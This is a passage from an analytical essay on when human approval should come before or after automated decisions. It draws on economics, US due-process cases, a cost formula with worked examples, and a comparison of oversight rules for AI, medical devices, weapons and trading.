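- **Waiting does less irreversible harm than acting.** This is true if a claimant keeps receiving money for another week, but not if a patient needs a shock from a defibrillator. The OECD also points out that the costs of a policy can be irreversible, as when a government pays for equipment that has only one use.
- **The wait brings new information.** A caseworker who reads the employer's wage record a second time learns nothing, so the option value is zero however serious the harm.
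- **The information arrives whether or not anyone acts.** Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this "independent learning". A payslip meets the condition, but some errors come to light only when a claimant complains that the money hasn't arrived. The agency would learn more about those from a small trial with quick repayment than from waiting.
- **The choice is all or nothing.** In their 1989 paper, Fisher and Hanemann prove their result only for this case. It fits a single stop or a single missile strike better than the question of how many payments a program should handle in its first month.

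The word "irreversible" also needs care. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that any loss is irreversible in a sense, because time runs in only one direction. An hour spent waiting for a password reset can't be recovered, but that hardly justifies having a human check every reset. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes precaution against irreversible harm as a sacrifice made to keep the status quo while new information comes in. Prior approval is a sacrifice of this kind, and whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the harm and the chance of preventing it.

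### Acting before or after harm

In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, Shavell (1984) compares rules that prevent harm with rules that make people pay for it afterwards. He identifies four factors that determine which works better: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether anyone will sue them, and what each approach costs to administer.

Irreversibility isn't on this list, but it affects how well making people pay for harm works. If money can make up for the loss, having to pay gives people a reason to be careful and also repairs the harm. It does neither properly if the harm is a death or is larger than everything the responsible person owns. In an example from Shavell's (2003) *Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law*, an act brings someone a benefit of 50 and has a 10 per cent chance of causing harm of 1,000. A penalty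 that applies only after harm deters them only if they have at least 500 to lose, while a penalty of 100 for the act itself deters anyone who has at least 50.

The four considerations favour different timings for the benefit program. The agency often knows more after the claimant has explained the bonus, which favours later review. It can pay arrears but can't give back a lost flat, which favours acting earlier. The chance that nobody will complain also favours acting earlier, since patients and doctors appealed only 11.5 per cent of Medicare Advantage refusals. Administrative cost favours later review, because a caseworker then handles only the disputed cases. Shavell's example is a police officer in every car, which could prevent much bad driving but would be absurdly expensive.

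Later remedies are also costly. Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, cites estimates that running the US liability system costs at least a dollar for every dollar victims receive. Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concludes that using liability and regulation together is generally best, because regulators lack knowledge and injurers may escape paying.

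This theory compares whole legal systems, not the moments at which a caseworker might act. An agency that feared large claims for compensation might hire caseworkers to check stops in advance even if no law required it. The theory therefore helps most in deciding when a law should require prior approval instead of leaving the choice to the agency. The case for a legal duty is strong if the people harmed rarely complain and money can't repair their loss.

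### Hearings before or after a loss

American judges faced a similar choice in cases about "due process", the constitutional rule that government must follow a fair procedure before it takes away someone's property. In the Supreme Court case *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before it stopped their aid. Recipients could ask a higher official to review the decision on paper before the aid stopped, but they could get a full hearing only afterwards, with back payments if they won.

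The Court held that the hearing had to take place before the aid stopped. Back payments were not enough, because stopping the aid could deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits". Such people also have to spend their time finding food and shelter, which makes it harder for them to challenge the decision. The state's own rules promised a hearing within 10 working days and a decision within another 12, but it conceded that it didn't keep to these limits. The Court recognised that officials may sometimes act before a hearing when the public is in danger, for instance by seizing food unfit to eat.

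Six years later, the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) reached the opposite result for disability benefits. The Court weighed the interest of the person affected, the risk of error and the likely value of extra safeguards, and the cost to the government. It held that a hearing after the payments stopped was enough, mainly because disability benefits don't depend on financial need and officials can usually decide eligibility from written medical reports.

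The Court said that any claim to an earlier hearing rests on the premise that a later one can't provide full relief. The facts suggest that this was true for Eldridge. According to the dissent, the family lost their home to foreclosure and their furniture to repossession, and the parents and children had to sleep in one bed. The majority reasoned from typical cases, but its own figures are not reassuring. The median family of a disabled worker had $940 in liquid assets in 1965, about four months of its income, while a decision after a hearing took more than a year.

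The Court also doubted that earlier hearings would prevent many errors. Reviewers reversed between 3.3 and 58.6 per cent of decisions, depending on the method of counting. The higher figure is the share of cases taken to a hearing, while the lower one is the share of all denials and leaves out errors that a quicker first review had already corrected. The Court treated these figures as relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new medical evidence on appeal, so a reversal didn't prove that the first decision had been careless.

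Neither case involved a machine, and in both cases officials examined the file before the payments stopped, so the cases don't settle whether a program may stop payments by itself. But Eldridge received the agency's reasons beforehand and could reply in writing. A program that stopped payments without notice would give claimants less than the Court accepted in *Mathews*. If the claimants depended on the money to live, this would be even harder to reconcile with *Goldberg*.

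### A formula for the choice

The three factors in *Mathews* can be written as a rough calculation. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are wrong and *L* the loss from a wrong decision that nobody corrects. Prior approval catches a share *b* of the errors before they do harm. Later review catches a share *a*, but correction then recovers only a share *r* of each loss. Prior approval is better if:

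*p × L × (b − r × a) > extra cost of prior approval per case*

Suppose 1 per cent of stops are wrong and each uncorrected error costs a claimant €1,000. Without any checks, errors would cost claimants an average of €10 per case. A caseworker catches 60 per cent of errors by checking before the stop, or 50 per cent by checking afterwards. Checking beforehand costs €3 more per case.

| Share of the loss that correction recovers (*r*) | Saved by prior approval | Saved by later review | Advantage of prior approval after its extra cost |
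|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all of it) | €6 | €5 | −€2 |
| 0.6 | €6 | €3 | €0 |
| 0.2 | €6 | €1 | €2 |
| 0 (none of it) | €6 | €0 | €3 |

Prior approval is therefore better when *r* is below 0.6. Irreversibility matters, but so do the other inputs. If the caseworker approves stops without much thought and catches only 20 per cent of errors, prior approval saves €2 but costs €3 more, so it is worse even when the harm is completely irreversible. If only one stop in 1,000 is wrong, it is also worse at every value of *r*, unless the loss is much larger than €1,000.

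Low appeal rates strengthen the case for prior approval. If later review depends on complaints and only 11.5 per cent of wrongly treated claimants complain, *a* can't exceed 0.115. Prior approval then saves at least €4.85 more than later review, which justifies its extra €3 cost even if repayment makes up for the whole loss. So a rule that relies on appeals can fail even when the harm is easy to repair.

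*r* also depends on when the later review happens. In the bounced rent example, early correction repaired the whole loss, while late correction repaired only part of it. A review on the day after each stop might therefore protect claimants almost as well as prior approval. A rule that requires "later review" without setting a deadline does not ensure that protection.

An agency can also use both prior approval and later review. If later review catches half of the errors that prior approval missed, adding prior approval to an existing system of later review saves *p × L × b × (1 − r × a)* per case. With the same figures, the saving is €6 when the harm is irreversible and €3 when it is fully reversible. Because the agency pays for later review anyway, it must compare this saving with the whole cost of checking in advance, not just the extra cost over later review.

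### When waiting does harm

Prior approval delays correct decisions as well as wrong ones. The condition therefore becomes:

*p × L × (b − r × a) > extra cost per case + average harm from delay*

The harm from delay can reverse the result. If a program that grants benefits makes lasting errors in 1 per cent of cases, with *r* at 0.2 and the other figures unchanged, prior approval has an advantage of €2 per case. If each day of waiting costs applicants an average of €1, because some of them borrow money or go without medicine, a two-day wait cancels that advantage. After more than three days, prior approval would be worse even if correction recovered nothing.

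Each minute of delay in using a defibrillator reduces the patient's chance of survival. If a doctor took two minutes to approve each shock, the delay would probably cause far more harm than the doctor would prevent by stopping wrong shocks.

When the program stops a benefit, by contrast, the agency bears the cost of waiting, since it keeps paying people who may not be entitled to the money. In *Goldberg*, the Court decided that the families' need outweighed this cost. In *Mathews*, it counted the payments to ineligible people as a reason against an earlier hearing and noted that the government would recover little of the money. The formula gives a euro lost by the agency the same weight as a euro lost by a claimant, which a legislator may reasonably reject.

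It also requires a figure for *L*, and many people would refuse to give one for a life. Sunstein (2008) distinguishes two views of irreversibility. One concerns the value of keeping options open, and the other holds that some harms are different in kind from losses that money can repair. On the second view, a person should perhaps decide on lethal force whatever the cost. Even then, the person can prevent harm only if they can catch some of the errors.

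### The rules compared

The table compares the main rules from each field. The times are rough figures for a typical case, and reversibility refers to the harm once it has occurred, not to the action. The two AI Act rows describe duties that will apply to stand-alone systems from December 2027.

| Rule | Typical harm | Reversible? | Time to harm | Required timing | Power or duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
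| AI Act, Article 14 | Lost benefit, job or loan | Partly | Days to months | Any time during use | Power |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Detention after a false match | Partly | Minutes to hours | Prior approval by two people | Duty, with exceptions |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Lost benefit or loan | Partly | Days to months | Usually after-the-fact review | Duty once the person asks |
| California's SB 1120 | Untreated illness | Often not | Hours to months | Prior approval of refusals | Duty |
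| Canada's directive, Levels III and IV | Lasting loss of income or rights | Hardly or not at all | Days to years | Prior approval | Duty |
| FDA rules on implanted defibrillators | Death | No | Minutes | Approval of the system | Power to adjust or suspend it |
| FDA rules on insulin controllers | Seizure or death | Often not | Under an hour to several hours | Approval of the system, then concurrent intervention | Power |
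| FDA rules on IDx-DR eye screening | Lost sight | Often not | Months to years | Approval of the system | Neither for a negative result |
| US Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons | Death | No | Seconds to hours | Approval of most systems, then activation | Duty to approve the system, limited power during an attack |
| Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Civilian deaths | No | Seconds to hours | Before the attack, and during it if a problem becomes apparent | Duty |
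| US nuclear launch policy | Mass death | No | Minutes | Prior approval | Duty |
| EU trading rules | Financial loss | Mostly, with money | Under a second to minutes | Preset limits, then concurrent intervention | Duty |
| UN Regulation No. 157 on automated cars | Death or injury in a crash | No | Seconds | Concurrent intervention | Power |
| Britain's 30-minute convention for nuclear plants | Release of radiation | No | Minutes to hours | Automatic action first, staff later | Power at first |
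| Singapore's framework for AI agents | Lost data or mistaken payments | Often not | Seconds | Prior approval | Recommendation |

Eleven of these 15 rules concern harm that people can rarely or never undo. Only four of the eleven call for a person to approve the individual action beforehand: California's, Canada's, the nuclear launch policy and Singapore's, which is not binding. The 15 rules are not a representative sample, but they don't suggest a general principle that irreversible harm requires prior approval.

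The required timing follows irreversibility most clearly in Canada's directive, although the questions on reversibility and duration contribute only a few points to the score that determines a system's level. California's rule also follows irreversibility well, because it requires a clinician only for refusals, the decisions that can cause lasting illness.

The required timing sometimes allows irreversible harm to occur without a human check. A patient with a false negative from IDx-DR may wait a year for the next test. A claimant can lose a flat before anyone answers a request under the GDPR. An autonomous weapon can kill someone an hour after the last human decision. The AI Act lets national law remove the two-person check for police and border control, where a false match can lead most directly to detention.

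Trading has the opposite mismatch, because the timing rules are strict even though most of the harm is financial. Under EU rules, software must check every order, alerts must go out within five seconds, and staff must monitor the program while it trades. Article 14 requires much less for decisions that can lead to people losing their homes.

### Speed, volume and habit

The required timing may depend on how much time there is to act. If so, rules for equally serious harms should differ when the harms develop at different speeds, and they often do. Defibrillators, automated cars and reactor safety systems must act within seconds or minutes, and the rules for them let the machine act first. An insurer's refusal can usually wait for a clinician, and California requires it to.

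Lack of time is a good explanation for why some rules leave the person out, but it doesn't explain the nuclear launch policy, which requires a human decision although the president may have only minutes. It also doesn't explain why other rules leave the person out when there is plenty of time. Nobody has to check a negative eye test, and US policy allows a loitering munition to search for targets without further approval when the operators have a working radio link.

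The number of decisions helps explain some of these cases. Nuclear launch decisions are rare, so keeping a person in charge of them adds few reviews, while a trading firm may send thousands of orders in a few seconds. California reduces the number of reviews by requiring them only for refusals. In Medicare Advantage, which has its own rules, refusals made up about 8 per cent of decisions in 2024, so reviewing only those would cut clinicians' review workload by more than 90 per cent.

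Two rules can concern similar harm, speed and volume and still differ on whether a human must decide. An insurer that wrongly refuses a scan may leave a disease undetected for months, and so may a false negative from IDx-DR. A clinician must make the decision to refuse the scan, but not the IDx-DR diagnosis. This is most likely because insurance law developed from disputes over individual refusals, while device law developed from the approval of products. The AI Act also borrows much of its structure from product safety law, which may be why Article 14 regulates what the provider builds more closely than what the overseer does.

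Habit is a weak explanation on its own, because it could account for almost any rule in hindsight. AI agents provide a better test, since regulators had few existing rules for them. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S et al., 2026) notes that existing policies often don't directly address systems that change something before a person reviews the result. When Singapore and Australia wrote new guidance for agents, they made irreversibility a reason for human involvement. This suggests that officials find the principle convincing when they start afresh. But much of the new guidance is voluntary, so it doesn't show that they would accept the consequences of making it law.

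The time available to decide and the irreversibility of the harm together explain the rules in the table better than either does alone. When a person has no time to decide, the rules usually rely on the machine and on those who approved it. When there is time, they sometimes require approval before an action that could cause lasting harm. These two factors do not easily explain the rules for eye screening, planned attacks by autonomous weapons, or benefit decisions under Article 14 and the GDPR.

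### Can limits and automatic stops replace the person?

Defenders of these rules can argue that people still exercise judgement, but earlier, when they test and approve the system, set its limits and decide when it must stop. An automatic limit works within milliseconds, applies to every case and is not subject to fatigue. In two cases, the person at the moment of action was the weaker safeguard. At Citigroup, a trader confirmed a mistaken order that an automatic limit on its total value would have blocked. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado also approved the attack.

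In terms of the formula, a good limit catches a large share of errors at almost no cost per case and without delaying correct decisions. It can replace a person at the moment of action if these conditions hold:

- Software can measure the sign of the error, such as the value of an order or the number of stops in an hour.
- The facts that people relied on when they set the limit are still true when the system acts.
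- The system has a safe state to enter when it reaches the limit.
- The harm that can occur below the limit is acceptable.

Trading meets these conditions fairly well. Software can measure the size of an order, a blocked order usually does little harm, and a firm can survive many small losses. The limit still has to work, and Knight Capital's failed because no automatic control enforced it. A defibrillator also meets the conditions reasonably well. It can measure the heart rhythm, and waiting for a person to decide would usually make the outcome worse.

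The defence is weaker when a single action can cause irreversible harm, because a limit restricts the total damage but doesn't protect the first person affected. If the benefit program pauses after stopping 100 payments in an hour, the limit prevents 800 of the 900 stops on the night it malfunctions. On an ordinary night it stops 40 payments an hour, and if 1 per cent of those stops are wrong, a claimant wrongly loses their payment every two and a half hours without triggering the pause. The software can't distinguish the wrong stops from the right ones, so someone has to check a payslip or make a phone call to find them.

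The same problem is more serious with weapons. Limits on time and area can stop a munition from searching all day or leaving the battlefield, but neither these limits nor the weapon's approval months earlier can help it identify the vehicle in front of it as a fuel lorry or detect that an ambulance has just arrived.

Another weakness of approving the system is that it accepts an error rate without identifying who will suffer from the errors. In the earlier example of a clinic that screens 1,000 people with IDx-DR, no limit or automatic stop will find the roughly 25 patients the software misses. A specialist could find some of them by reviewing all 741 negative results. If each review cost €20 and the specialist caught 60 per cent of the errors, the clinic would spend about €15,000 to find 15 more patients, or €1,000 per patient.
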